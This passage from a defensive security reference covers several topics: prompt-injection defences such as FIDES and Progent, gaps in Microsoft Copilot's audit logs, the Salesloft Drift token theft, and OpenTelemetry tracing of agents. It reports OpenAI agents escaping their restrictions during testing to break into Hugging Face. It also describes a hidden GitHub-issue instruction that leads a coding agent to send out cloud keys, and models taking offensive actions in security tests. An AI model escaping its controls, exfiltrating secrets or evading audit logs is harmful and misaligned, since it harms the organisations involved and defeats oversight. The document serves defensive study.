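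Narisetty and colleagues point out that most of the evidence for rules enforced outside the model also comes from fixed lists of attacks. They tried an adaptive attack on Progent, a system that restricts tool calls, and it succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time, compared with 4.2 per cent for the standard attacks and 25.8 per cent without the defence. This result is only mildly encouraging because they used one attack template on a small model. FLOWSH's test was harsher because it gave the attacker control of the model's output. Even so, the rules depend on correct labels, and if software marks an attacker's document as trusted, they will let it steer the agent.

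Rules can also leave a route uncovered, as they did in EchoLeak. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions during internal training and testing, with some model-level safeguards switched off. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could use a shared service for downloading software packages, which could make outside requests for them. They used it to break into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Teams service played a similar role for Copilot. The paper concludes that outside controls have to cover such indirect routes, but acknowledges that this is difficult.

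The evidence favours using rules enforced from outside the agent for actions that could do serious harm, and training for the judgements that rules can't make. The rules would guarantee Dana that a hijacked agent can't send the contract to a stranger, if the labels are right and the rules cover every way the agent can send data out. Training makes an email less likely to hijack the agent.

### An optional feature for developers

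Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its software for building agents. Developers have to switch it on. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) recommends FIDES for agents that read outside content and can take sensitive actions, but says developers building prototypes can leave it out if its labelling would slow them down.

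If a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES also treats that tool's data as trusted and public. This keeps existing tools working, but an unlabelled email tool could bring in an attacker's message with no restrictions. Microsoft is asking developers whether unlabelled data should count as untrusted instead, which would be safer but would probably cause more blocked actions and approval requests.

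## Microsoft's Copilot audit records: actions that left no entry

Microsoft said nobody had exploited EchoLeak. A customer checking this for its own staff would have started with the Microsoft 365 audit log, which records what people and software do in the company's account. In 2025, security researchers reported two gaps in that log, both of which occurred even with logging switched on. Copilot could summarise a file without the file appearing in the log, and somebody could change an agent's security settings without leaving an entry.

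### What the log holds and what it leaves out

If an organisation has auditing turned on, Microsoft 365 writes a record each time someone uses Copilot. According to Microsoft, the record includes the user, the time, the app and every file, email or other item that Copilot opened to produce its answer. For each item, it can give the name, location and sensitivity label, whether Copilot read or changed the item, and whether Microsoft's software detected a prompt injection in it. The record has an ID for each prompt and reply, but not their text.

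Suppose Dana, the account manager, asks Copilot what discount a contract draft offers her client. The record would show that Copilot opened the contract for her at 10:14, but not her question or the figure in the answer. If Copilot opened four other documents at the same time, the record would list all five without showing which ones the answer drew on.

Microsoft stores the text elsewhere. The table draws on *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a Microsoft employee's guide for people who collect evidence.

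| What an investigator wants to know | Where Microsoft keeps it |
|---|---|
| Who used Copilot, when and in which app | Audit log |
| Which files and emails Copilot opened | Audit log |
| What the user asked and what Copilot answered | Hidden folder in the user's mailbox |
| What Copilot remembers about the user | Hidden folder among the mailbox's contacts |
| Documents written with Copilot Pages | SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service |

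Privacy is a good reason for this split. *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, a guide by Soto from the log-analysis company Splunk, says Microsoft left the text out deliberately, just as the audit log omits the body of an email. People put confidential and personal matters into prompts, and administrators who can read the audit log have no general need to see them. If the log included the text, an attacker who took over one administrator's account could read what the whole company had been asking Copilot. This explanation is Splunk's, not Microsoft's, but it is plausible.

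The investigator needs separate privileges and a different tool, eDiscovery, which companies mainly use to gather evidence for lawsuits. A keyword search there returns only the messages that contain the keyword, so it may find Copilot's answer without Dana's question. A paid option adds the rest of the conversation from the 12 hours before and after. An order to preserve Dana's mailbox doesn't cover her Copilot Pages, which need a separate order, and no such order can preserve Copilot's memories.

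The text of the conversation may also be gone. Microsoft tells customers how to set the retention period for Copilot conversations to zero days, which a company might do to protect its staff's privacy. For agents built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making custom agents, the audit log then holds an ID for a transcript that no longer exists.

This design can still work well if the audit log is complete, because investigators can use it to decide whose conversations to open. If the log omits a file, they may have no reason to look at the right mailbox.

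### The file that disappeared from the log

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training and monitoring company Pistachio, was testing a feature that Pistachio was developing when he noticed that the audit log sometimes omitted files that Copilot had read. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* gives his account. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a file, the log normally listed the file. If the user also asked Copilot not to link to the file, Copilot still summarised it, but the log did not list it.

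heise online's *AI assistant* describes the result as an empty log entry. A company could therefore probably have seen that an employee had used Copilot at a certain time, but not what Copilot had read. The ordinary record of a person opening a file wouldn't have helped, because Microsoft 365 doesn't create one when Copilot opens the file on that person's behalf. Korman considers this correct, since the person didn't open the file directly, but it meant that the Copilot entry was the only one in the audit log that could have named the file.

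The published accounts don't give the technical cause. The behaviour suggests that Microsoft's software built the list of files from the links in the reply rather than from the step that fetched the files. If so, users could change the audit record by wording their requests differently, which would make it poor evidence. Software can record that it opened a file whatever the model later writes, so this gap did not result from the difficulty of tracing how a model uses its sources.

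Korman gives the example of an employee who collects documents before leaving to start a competing company. Ordinary downloads would leave a record, but Copilot summaries without links would not. The employee could do this with any file that Copilot could open for them, including files they had never used with Copilot.

The flaw meant that an employee could misuse legitimate access to files without leaving the usual evidence. It did not give anyone access to additional files, because Copilot can open only what the signed-in user is allowed to see. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, nevertheless refers to "unauthorized access".

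The conversation copies in the mailbox might have partly made up for the missing audit entry. If Microsoft 365 had stored them normally, an investigator who already suspected the employee could have found the request and the summary. Starting from the file and finding everyone who had read it would have been much harder, because the summary might not contain the file's name.

Korman wrote that any company with Copilot licences probably had an incorrect log, since an employee could trigger the flaw by accident. Korman had triggered it that way, which makes the claim believable, but had no screenshot because Copilot had removed the conversation from its history. Nobody has published a count of affected records or companies.

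### An earlier warning and the fix

Michael Bargury, co-founder of the AI security company Zenity, found the problem before Korman did. He gave a talk on attacking Copilot at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. Schwartz (2024), in *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers*, reported his warning that attackers could use Copilot to take data without producing logs. Zenity's *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* includes a demonstration of reading sensitive content "without leaving a trace". Korman later learned of the talk and added a note that Bargury had disclosed the same flaw a year earlier. Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion* also treats the two findings as the same issue.

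Bargury told Schwartz that Microsoft's attack-testing team knew about the Black Hat presentations. If Korman and Petri are right that the flaw was the same, Microsoft left it open for about a year after a public demonstration. That would also explain why heise online says Microsoft had known for months, even though Korman reported the flaw only six weeks before the fix.

Microsoft acted faster after that report. Korman saw Copilot's behaviour change by 10 July, while Microsoft's tracking page still listed staff as trying to reproduce the problem. Microsoft released the full fix on 17 August.

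Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) tested the fix a few days later by asking Copilot to find and summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference. The audit record now listed the files Copilot had consulted. The copy of the conversation in the mailbox also listed them, which was apparently new. This was a single test, but it used the same kind of request that had previously kept the file out of the audit record.

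Office 365 IT Pros points out that a fuller log has a legal drawback. If the log shows that Copilot opened a file, even briefly during a search, the other side in a lawsuit could demand the file as potentially relevant. A company may therefore have mixed feelings about a complete log, although an incomplete one would be harder to defend in court.

### No notice to customers

Before the fix, Korman asked Microsoft when it would issue a CVE number, which identifies a software flaw in the public catalogue that security teams follow. Microsoft replied that it assigns CVEs when customers have to take action, and that it would update Copilot automatically. On 14 August, it told Korman that it had no plans to disclose the flaw.

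The reply didn't match Microsoft's published policy. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft promised to issue CVEs for critical cloud flaws whether or not customers had to do anything. Cloud companies used to say nothing about flaws they had fixed on their own servers, reasoning that customers had nothing to install. Security researchers had long complained about this, according to TechTarget.

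Microsoft has kept that promise in other cases. The Stack reports that Microsoft issued CVEs for three critical flaws in Azure, its cloud platform, that required no action from customers. Security Point Break (2026) lists another CVE from May 2026 with the maximum severity of 10. EchoLeak also received a CVE.

When Korman pointed to the policy, Microsoft changed its reason and said it had rated the logging flaw "important", the level below "critical". Korman accepts that this is consistent with the policy but objects to the policy itself. Under the CVE programme's rules, a supplier should disclose a flaw if it could cause significant harm or "requires action or risk assessment by parties other than" the supplier. Customers had no patch to install after August 2025, but they still had a risk to assess because they might have relied on an incomplete log. The rule uses the word "should", so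 it allows exceptions.

Korman has the better argument about this type of flaw. Repairing an ordinary security hole makes customers safer from that day on, but repairing a logging fault improves only new entries, and customers may need the old ones months later for an investigation or a lawsuit. Korman describes no repair of the earlier records and warned that logs from before 18 August might be incomplete, which a hospital would want to know if it uses the log to show who has seen patient files.

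With a notice, customers could also have marked the affected period as unreliable and searched stored conversations for requests to leave out links before their retention rules deleted the text. Security Point Break notes that customers facing a flaw in a cloud service can only audit logs, review their settings and trust the supplier's repair. In this case, they couldn't fully rely on the logs.

Microsoft's list of flaws has a column that shows whether customers need to act. Its 2024 policy acknowledges that some customers don't want to spend time on CVEs that require no action, and the column lets them filter those out. Microsoft could have used the same column for an "important" logging flaw, so that the notice didn't distract security teams from flaws they need to fix.

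Microsoft did let Korman publish from 18 August. Customers could then learn about the gap from Korman's post or the news coverage, but that depended on Korman being willing to write about it.

### Four changes that Copilot Studio did not log

Less than two weeks after the Copilot fix, researchers at Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, found a different gap in Copilot Studio. Microsoft's documentation said that administrative changes were logged by default for every customer. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), by Katie Knowles, describes how the researchers tested this. They created an agent, changed its settings, waited 24 hours and compared the audit log with Microsoft's list of events.

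Four kinds of change were missing:

- a change to the agent's authentication, which controls who has to log in to use it
- a change to its connection to Application Insights, a monitoring service that can store the agent's conversations
- sharing the agent with other users
- publishing a new version of it

Together, these gaps could have hidden every step of a data theft. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed its login requirement, switched off conversation logging and published the new version. An outsider could then have asked the agent for internal data without logging in. The conversation would have left no Copilot entry in the audit log either, because Microsoft 365 creates those entries only for logged-in users.

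Datadog does not report that anyone did this. An attacker would have needed an insider's permissions or a stolen account, and would have left some traces, such as the login to Copilot Studio and general records of requests to Microsoft's platform. An investigator could have used these to list who had worked in Copilot Studio that day, but not to identify who had removed the login requirement.

Microsoft accepted the report and reproduced the problem, but the repair did not last.

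| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 August 2025 | Datadog finds the gaps |
| 2 September | Datadog reports them to Microsoft |
| 15 September | Microsoft confirms that it can reproduce the problem |
| 23 September | Microsoft rates it "important" |
| 15 October | Datadog confirms that all four changes now leave entries |
| 13 November | Datadog reports that two of the four are missing again |
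| 16 December | Microsoft says another fix is due by 15 January |
| 16 January 2026 | Datadog finds that one of the two now appears sometimes |
| 2 March | Microsoft says its engineers can't reproduce the problem |
| 10 March | Datadog publishes its findings |

Datadog had also reported a fifth event. Microsoft replied in November that its logging worked as intended and changed the documentation to match.

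The two gaps that returned, which concerned authentication and conversation logging, were the most useful for hiding a theft. By then, an investigator would have seen that someone had published a new version of the agent, but might not have seen that it let strangers use it.

Datadog could still be right despite Microsoft's statement in March, because Datadog saw the entries appear occasionally or not at all, and an engineer can easily miss an intermittent fault. Microsoft had also said in December that it was preparing another fix, so it seems to have accepted then that something needed repair. But Datadog writes in its article that the two events were still unreliable, and later, in a passage on searching the logs, describes them as "now logging correctly", wording that may be left over from an earlier draft.

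Another user saw a similar fault in February 2026. In *Copilot Studio Auditing*, a post on Microsoft's community forum, sachinajjaplar (2026) reported that changing an agent's authentication in a test account had produced an entry for a changed icon. This is one unverified report, and the fault is slightly different because an entry did appear. The effect could be much the same, though, since an automatic alert for authentication changes would not go off and few investigators would think to examine a new icon.

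A smaller problem is that Datadog's suggested search for changes to conversation logging uses a longer event name than Microsoft's list does, so a security team that searches for only one exact name could miss entries under the other. Datadog did see all four events in October, so the difference in names is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement.

Pistachio, Zenity and Datadog all sell security products and benefit from publicity about weaknesses in Microsoft's. Datadog also uses its article to promote its detection rules for Copilot Studio. However, Microsoft rated both logging problems "important" and changed its software in response, so the central findings have support beyond the companies' own accounts. Their commercial interest is more reason for caution about broader claims, such as Korman's estimate that most customers' logs were wrong.

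### Developments since then

Datadog's timeline ends with Microsoft's statement of 2 March 2026 and records no final fix for the two events. A company can run Datadog's test itself by changing the settings of a harmless agent and checking the log the next day. It would need to repeat the test periodically because the fault was intermittent.

In autumn 2025, Microsoft announced new audit entries that record when administrators publish, deploy, update or remove agents across the company, again on by default. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* tested the new entries and found them only for agents made in Copilot Studio. Microsoft 365 keeps them for up to 180 days, or up to 365 with a more expensive licence, so a company that discovers a leak a year later may find no entries.

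In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) published a playbook for investigating incidents that involve Copilot and Azure AI services. Microsoft acknowledges in the announcement that signals from its security products "do not form a coherent account" without structure, and the playbook provides searches that link them. According to TechInformed, the full method requires several Microsoft security products and senior administrator permissions, which smaller companies may not have.

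Investigators who follow the playbook use the files listed in Copilot's records to work out how much data an incident affected, so it matters more that the list is complete. With the flaw that Korman found, they would have underestimated the damage without any sign that something was missing.

The playbook also includes a search for agents that people can use without logging in. The search reads each agent's current settings, so it could reveal an exposed agent even if Copilot Studio had failed to log the change. It would not help if the attacker had copied the data and restored the login requirement before anyone ran the search.

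## The Salesloft Drift breach: stolen access tokens from a chat product

In August 2025, intruders used stolen access tokens to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of companies that used Drift, an AI chat product. By contrast, no one has confirmed a theft through EchoLeak or the gaps in Copilot's audit log, both of which researchers found. Drift talks to visitors on a company's website and turns promising conversations into sales leads in Salesforce. Its owner, Salesloft, makes software for sales teams.

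### One supplier with tokens for many companies

Drift needs access to Salesforce even when no employee is logged in, for example to record a lead at two in the morning. An administrator therefore connects the two products once, through OAuth, and Salesforce issues Drift an access token and a refresh token. The access token usually expires within hours, but Drift can use the refresh token to get new ones, often for months, until somebody revokes it.

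Salesloft held these tokens for its Drift customers, so a customer with strict password rules and well-trained staff could still lose data if someone broke into Salesloft.

Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports the findings of Mandiant, Google's incident response firm. From March to June 2025, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. The intruder then entered Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections. Mandiant dates the start of the intrusion to 22 March, about four and a half months before the first known theft from a customer. The published summary does not explain how the intruder first got into the GitHub account.

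A Google analyst explains in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, reports that the intruders also took valid tokens for hundreds of services besides Salesforce that customers could connect, including Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

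### What the intruders took, and from how many

The main public account is *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google's threat intelligence team. It reports that the thefts from Salesforce began on 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. The intruders exported customer accounts, user details, sales opportunities and support cases, then searched them for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support cases can contain these credentials because customers sometimes paste keys or log files into requests for help. On 9 August the intruders also used Drift's email tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

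Google told CyberScoop that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, while Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers". Both can be true, since 700 companies are a small part of Salesforce's customer base. Later accounts often drop the word "potentially". For example, *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), a post by the login software company Okta, says that attackers compromised the applications of more than 700 entities. But CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* includes Okta among the 700 targets, and the attempt on Okta failed, so the number of organisations that lost data may be lower.

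The criminal group ShinyHunters claimed to have stolen 1.5 billion records from 760 companies, according to TechRadar, but extortionists have reason to exaggerate. Google's Austin Larsen told Krebs on Security in September 2025 that no compelling evidence linked the theft to ShinyHunters or any other known group, although SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) attributes the theft to the group.

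Some victims needed more than one attempt to establish what they had lost. The security company Zscaler published its account, *Salesloft Drift Supply Chain Incident* (Curry, 2025), on 30 August and had to add support-case information on 3 September and again on 7 September. Zscaler describes this information as case "header" content, but the listed fields include the description of the problem and the resolution notes, where customers' confidential details could easily appear.

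### How the theft came to light

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, and Google says the attacks then stopped. Salesforce contacted the data company Rubrik on 22 August after detecting unusual activity by the Drift application, according to Rubrik's *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Supply Chain Incident Response* (2025). Salesloft's first notice says Salesloft detected "a security issue" in Drift. Neither account explains what revealed the intrusion.

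Salesloft's first notice asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, as Krebs on Security points out, didn't mention the token theft. It also assured customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce that the problem didn't affect them. This turned out to be wrong when Google discovered the email thefts on 28 August. Google then revoked the Drift Email tokens, so the action on 20 August apparently hadn't covered them.

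Salesloft said it had notified all affected customers. Elastic, a software company, received no notification but checked anyway because it used Drift. Its Salesforce data was untouched, but it found one exposed email account, which a company waiting to be notified could have missed.

Cleaning up was easier where Drift used OAuth, because Salesloft could invalidate those tokens centrally by replacing its own client keys. Customers who had connected other services with API keys they managed themselves had to revoke those keys at each service.

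### Cloudflare's reconstruction

Cloudflare (2025), the network company, published the most detailed account by a victim. It managed support requests in Salesforce and used Drift to let visitors to its website contact it. Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare about the breach on 23 August. Cloudflare then reconstructed the intruder's actions, in some cases to the second.

| Time in August 2025 (UTC) | What the records showed |
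|---|---|
| 9th, 11:51 | A failed attempt to check whether a Cloudflare API token worked |
| 12th, 22:14 | A login to Salesforce with the stolen Drift credential, then a request for a list of all record types |
| 13th, 19:33 | A request for the structure of support cases, then a broad query of their contents |
| 14th, 00:17 to 11:09 | Counts of accounts, contacts and users; queries about support staff; a check of Salesforce's limits on requests |
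| 16th, 19:28 | A count of all support cases |
| 17th, 11:11:56 to 11:15:18 | A bulk export of the text of support cases, from a new network address |
| 17th, 11:15:42 | Deletion of the export job |

The login records contained times and network addresses, and the request records contained the text of many queries. The intruder removed what Cloudflare calls the primary evidence by deleting the export job, but other log entries survived and showed both the export and the deletion. Larsen and colleagues also found that deleting jobs left the logs intact. They advised victims to check Salesforce's event logs for the Drift account and to ask Salesforce for the exact queries, so a company's own records might not have been enough.

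The export took less than three and a half minutes, too little time for most security teams to react. But by then the intruder had been looking around for more than four days and had left clues in the records. Salesloft says that genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known list of network addresses, and the intruder's two addresses weren't on it. The intruder's tools also sent identifying strings such as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher", which would have been odd for a chat product. These clues would have been much harder to spot at the time, because the first address belonged to Amazon's cloud, where Drift also ran, and the intruder was using a valid credential.

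Cloudflare acknowledges that records of traffic between two suppliers can be difficult to collect, but recommends that security teams monitor them.

The records showed which type of data the intruder had exported from Cloudflare, but the secrets were somewhere in free text that customers had written. Cloudflare therefore assumed that the intruder had taken all the text in its support cases, including subject lines, correspondence and contact details. It excluded attachments because the investigation found that the intruder had taken only text. Cloudflare told customers to treat any password, key or log they had shared in that text as compromised.

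Cloudflare still had the original cases, so its staff wrote scanners to search them for known patterns of secrets and for strings random enough to be keys. They found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity involving them. Cloudflare couldn't replace a customer's password to another company's service. It could only warn the customer, which it did on 2 September, 16 days after the export.

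Cloudflare at least didn't have to trace data through a model, because the export went straight from Salesforce to the intruder.

### Why a stolen token failed at Okta

Okta used Drift and had connected it to Salesforce. When Okta learned of the breach, it checked its logs and found that someone had tried to use a stolen Drift token to access its Salesforce account. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that Salesforce refused the connection, even though the token was valid, because the request came from an IP address that Okta hadn't approved.

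Other Drift customers could have set the same restriction. Drift had declared its network addresses before the attack, and Salesforce could restrict connected applications by address. But an administrator had to configure this, and Okta calls the work a "significant effort", partly because Okta also restricted its own employees' access. Okta adds that many software suppliers don't offer this control. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* correctly state that the breach didn't stem from a flaw in its core platform, but a stricter default for connected applications might have stopped many of the thefts.

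An address restriction wouldn't help if the intruder sent the requests from Drift's own servers, which may have been possible because the intruder had already entered Drift's cloud environment. Okta also recommends using a cryptographic key to bind each token to the program that received it, so that a copied token is useless elsewhere, though the supplier must then protect the key too. Okta sells products that support this method, but its own experience is good evidence for the simpler address restriction.

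Another security company, Sophos (2025), avoided most of the risk because it used Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce. However, it presumably gave up some of the convenience of automatic leads.

### A breach that didn't need AI

The intruders used stolen access tokens and did not trick Drift's model. There are no planted instructions in the published findings, and the intruders could have done the same with tokens from a calendar or an accounting program. The breach is therefore not evidence of how well chat products resist prompt injection.

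Later thefts confirm that the weakness isn't specific to AI. From late October 2025, attackers stole valid tokens from Gainsight, a maker of customer management software, and used them against its customers' Salesforce accounts. According to Okta, more than 200 organisations' tokens were at risk. In June 2026, an intruder reached sales data through Klue, a market intelligence service (Millward, 2026, *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*). At least five cybersecurity firms confirmed that the breach had affected them (Poireault, 2026, *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms*).

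All three suppliers had standing access to their customers' data, which is convenient because the software can work at any hour without anyone logging in. This access also makes a thief hard to recognise. Joshua Wright, a security specialist quoted by Krebs on Security, explains that such attacks often go undetected because the intruder uses only the access that a legitimate user already has. The theft appears in the log as the Drift account reading Salesforce, which is that account's normal activity.

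### Standing access for agents

The problem is likely to be worse with general-purpose agents, because their normal behaviour varies more. A chat product that creates sales leads has little reason to export every support case, so a security team could set an alert for that. A general-purpose agent might export them all once because a manager asked for a summary of complaints. An alert that catches data theft would then also interrupt legitimate work.

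*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) finds the same weakness in coding agents. They often use whatever keys are on the developer's computer, and anyone who copies those keys can use them from any machine. Services that receive the requests can't distinguish the agent from the developer. The Drift breach shows that replacing fixed keys with OAuth wouldn't be enough alone, since the stolen Salesforce tokens were OAuth tokens.

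Newer standards can have the same problem. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) examines A2A, a protocol that lets agents communicate with each other. A2A uses OAuth but sets no strict expiry times for tokens used in sensitive operations, and its tokens usually grant more access than an agent needs for its job.

Ganesan proposes giving each agent a separate key for each service, held in secure hardware that prevents copying. A named person would sign a statement of what the agent may do and for how long, and would approve each high-risk action. A cloud agent's key would last for one task. If Drift had worked this way, and its customers had classed bulk exports as high-risk, the intruder would have needed somebody at Cloudflare to approve the export on 17 August.

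Ganesan hasn't built a full implementation. The design would also complicate chat products like Drift, which serve visitors all night and would need either permission that lasts beyond a single conversation or software that issues a new key for each one. An intruder who controlled the agent could still misuse whatever the signed statement allowed without further approval, such as reading one customer's record at a time.

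## Tracing an agent's actions: what current monitoring tools record and miss

Cloudflare could reconstruct most of the Drift theft because the intruder's queries all went to Salesforce, which logged them. An agent's task usually runs through several services and a model, so an investigator also needs a record that links the steps. Engineers developed tracing for a similar problem long before agents existed. One click on a shopping site can send requests to dozens of programs, and a trace follows the click through all of them.

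### OpenTelemetry and a sample trace

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for producing traces. A developer adds a software library, called an instrumentation, that creates a span whenever the program does something worth timing and sends it to a monitoring product. Every span has its own ID, the ID of the span that started it and a trace ID that the whole task shares. When one program calls another, it can pass along the trace ID so that both programs' spans appear in the same trace.

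OpenTelemetry also publishes conventions, which are agreed names for the fields in a span. Without them, one product might use "model" and another "engine" for the same field, and a security team would have to write every search twice. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to models and tools, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds fields for agents.

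The table applies both documents to the disputed invoice from the start of this reference. The span names follow the conventions, and the times and sizes are illustrative.

| Span | Seconds | Main fields |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent billing-agent` | 0.0 to 6.6 | Agent name, conversation ID |
| `execute_tool read_email` | 0.1 to 0.5 | Tool name |
| `chat example-model` | 0.5 to 2.4 | Provider, model, 1,150 tokens in, 45 out |
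| `execute_tool get_customer` | 2.4 to 2.9 | Tool name, call ID |
| `chat example-model` | 2.9 to 6.1 | Provider, model, 3,900 tokens in, 120 out |
| `execute_tool post_message` | 6.1 to 6.5 | Tool name, call ID |

The first span covers the whole task and is the parent of the other five. The second model call took almost half the total time. Its input was 2,750 tokens longer than the first call's, so the customer record probably entered the context window between the two calls. But the trace doesn't show whose record it was or what the Slack message contained.

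### Content is off by default

The conventions do have fields for that information, but a program fills them only if someone switches them on.

| Information | Field | Status in the conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested | `gen_ai.request.model` | Required if available |
| Name of the tool | `gen_ai.tool.name` | Recommended |
| Size of the input | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | Recommended |
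| Tool's inputs, such as the customer number | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Opt-in |
| Tool's result, such as the customer record | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Opt-in |
| Text sent to the model | `gen_ai.input.messages` | Opt-in |
| Model's reply | `gen_ai.output.messages` | Opt-in |

OpenTelemetry explains that prompts and replies are often large and sensitive. Storing them can be expensive, can fall under privacy rules and may require stricter access controls than ordinary performance data. Instrumentations therefore "SHOULD NOT capture them by default", but should offer the option. During testing, developers can record the content directly in spans. For live systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in a separate store with its own access controls and putting only a reference in the span. An earlier version of the conventions listed a common format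 for these references as future work, which left each company to design its own.

The database company Greptime (2026) shows that a developer can trace calls to OpenAI's models by adding one line of Python code, but the trace includes prompts and replies only if the developer turns on another setting. A company could easily believe it had set up agent monitoring, then discover during an investigation that it had recorded only names, times and sizes.

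The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies give nearly the opposite advice. They recommend comprehensive logging by default and monitoring that includes prompts, tool calls, memory, internal reasoning, decisions and actions. They also want the logs to show which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved.

The two recommendations serve different readers. Engineers use telemetry to keep a system running, and many of them may have access to it. They rarely need a customer's payment history, but an investigator may need it. A separate, restricted store for content could serve both groups, but somebody has to set it up before the incident.

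### An unfinished standard

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still changing. In May 2026, Greptime described them as being in "Development", the stage before a stable version. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June so they could change on their own schedule. On 21 August they were still in Development, with no official release. The old page, OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions*, now only directs readers to the new repository.

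Older instrumentations should keep producing their current version of the fields unless the user chooses the new one. This protects existing dashboards and alerts. But two products in the same company may then use different names for the same information, and a search for one name would miss data recorded under the other.

OpenTelemetry warns that the provider field in a trace is based on the information available to the instrumentation and may differ from the actual provider, so it does not reliably show which company received the data. Several companies offer their models through the same interface as OpenAI, so a trace could list OpenAI as the provider when the text went to another company. The server's address is a better guide, but OpenTelemetry only recommends recording it.

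Some tool calls may be missing from the trace. Developers often run tools directly from their own code, which automatic instrumentation may not cover, so OpenTelemetry encourages them to add spans for those calls by hand. A company can also keep only a sample of its traces to save money. A sample of one trace in ten is enough to measure average speed, but it could miss the evidence of a theft. OpenTelemetry's conventions let a program store prompts and replies even for traces outside the sample, if the developer has written the code to do it.

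### What a full trace can still miss

Even if the software company records every prompt, reply and tool result, and keeps every trace, it may still be unable to say where a customer's data went.

Text searches can miss customer data that a model has paraphrased. If an agent reads a customer's record and then writes "handle with care, money is tight" in Slack, a search for the customer's name or invoice numbers won't find the message. A trace can prove that the model had the record when it wrote the message, but not that the model used it.

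With a full recording, unlike a bare event log, an investigator could remove the customer record from the saved prompt, run the model again and see whether the warning about money disappears. Anthropic used a similar method to study security tests in which its models had attacked real systems. It edited a saved transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, then reran the model and found that it still took offensive actions.

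Rerunning the invoice case once wouldn't settle the question, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. OpenTelemetry has fields for the exact model version, the temperature (how much randomness the program allows) and the seed (a number that starts the random choices), but reusing the seed only makes the same result more likely. The investigator would have to repeat the test many times with and without the record, and the answer would be a probability. If the provider had retired the model, the test would be impossible.

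Tools cause a different gap because they can pass data on outside the agent's monitoring, as in the earlier example of the address check. The six agencies warn that a faulty tool could leak data this way unnoticed, and that an attacker could use a tool to take data out quietly. The trace can continue inside the tool only if the tool's operator also produces spans, accepts the trace ID and shares the results. An outside supplier has little reason to give customers a full view of its internal systems.

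A similar break occurs when one agent hands work to another. If the billing agent passes the dispute to a refund agent that another company hosts, the billing agent's trace may contain a single span for the whole refund. What the refund agent read is recorded in the other company's log, possibly under a different ID. The agencies describe a case in which several agents together produce a payment error, and fragmented logs make it hard to find the decision that caused it. They recommend a unified audit log of everything agents send each other, which is realistic inside one company but much harder across several.

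An agent may act with a person's own access. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers on agent security, describes a hypothetical developer who asks a coding agent to summarise issues on GitHub. An instruction hidden in one issue makes the agent read the developer's cloud keys and send them to an outside address. Nobody notices for days because the log contains only ordinary tool calls, with nothing to connect the file read to the web request.

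If the agent then used those keys, the cloud provider's log wouldn't show whether the agent or the developer had used them. The agent's trace could show this, but an investigator would need to already suspect the agent and know where to find the trace.

### Checking the trace against the computer

For tools that run on the same computer as the agent, the operating system provides a second source of evidence. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) distinguishes between what an agent's software reports and what the machine records. A span for a command doesn't prove that the command ran. The operating system can show which programs started, which files changed and which connections opened, but not the request that led to them.

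ExecWeave collects both kinds of record and joins them in a graph. When an agent reports that it is running a command, the software looks for a matching program that started in the next few seconds. If it finds exactly one, it adds a link and marks it as an inference. If it finds two or more, it adds no link, because a wrong one could attribute one agent's actions to another.

This caution works only when the record includes all the candidates. In one test, Wong and Chen removed the real program from the record and left a single lookalike, and ExecWeave could link the command to the lookalike. The same mistake could happen in ordinary use, because the version that runs on all major operating systems checks for running programs only at intervals. They measured how often it missed short-lived programs.

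| How long the program ran | Time between checks | Runs in which ExecWeave saw it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 milliseconds | 20 milliseconds | 18 of 30 |
| 16 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds | 0 of 30 |
| 61 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds | 21 of 30 |
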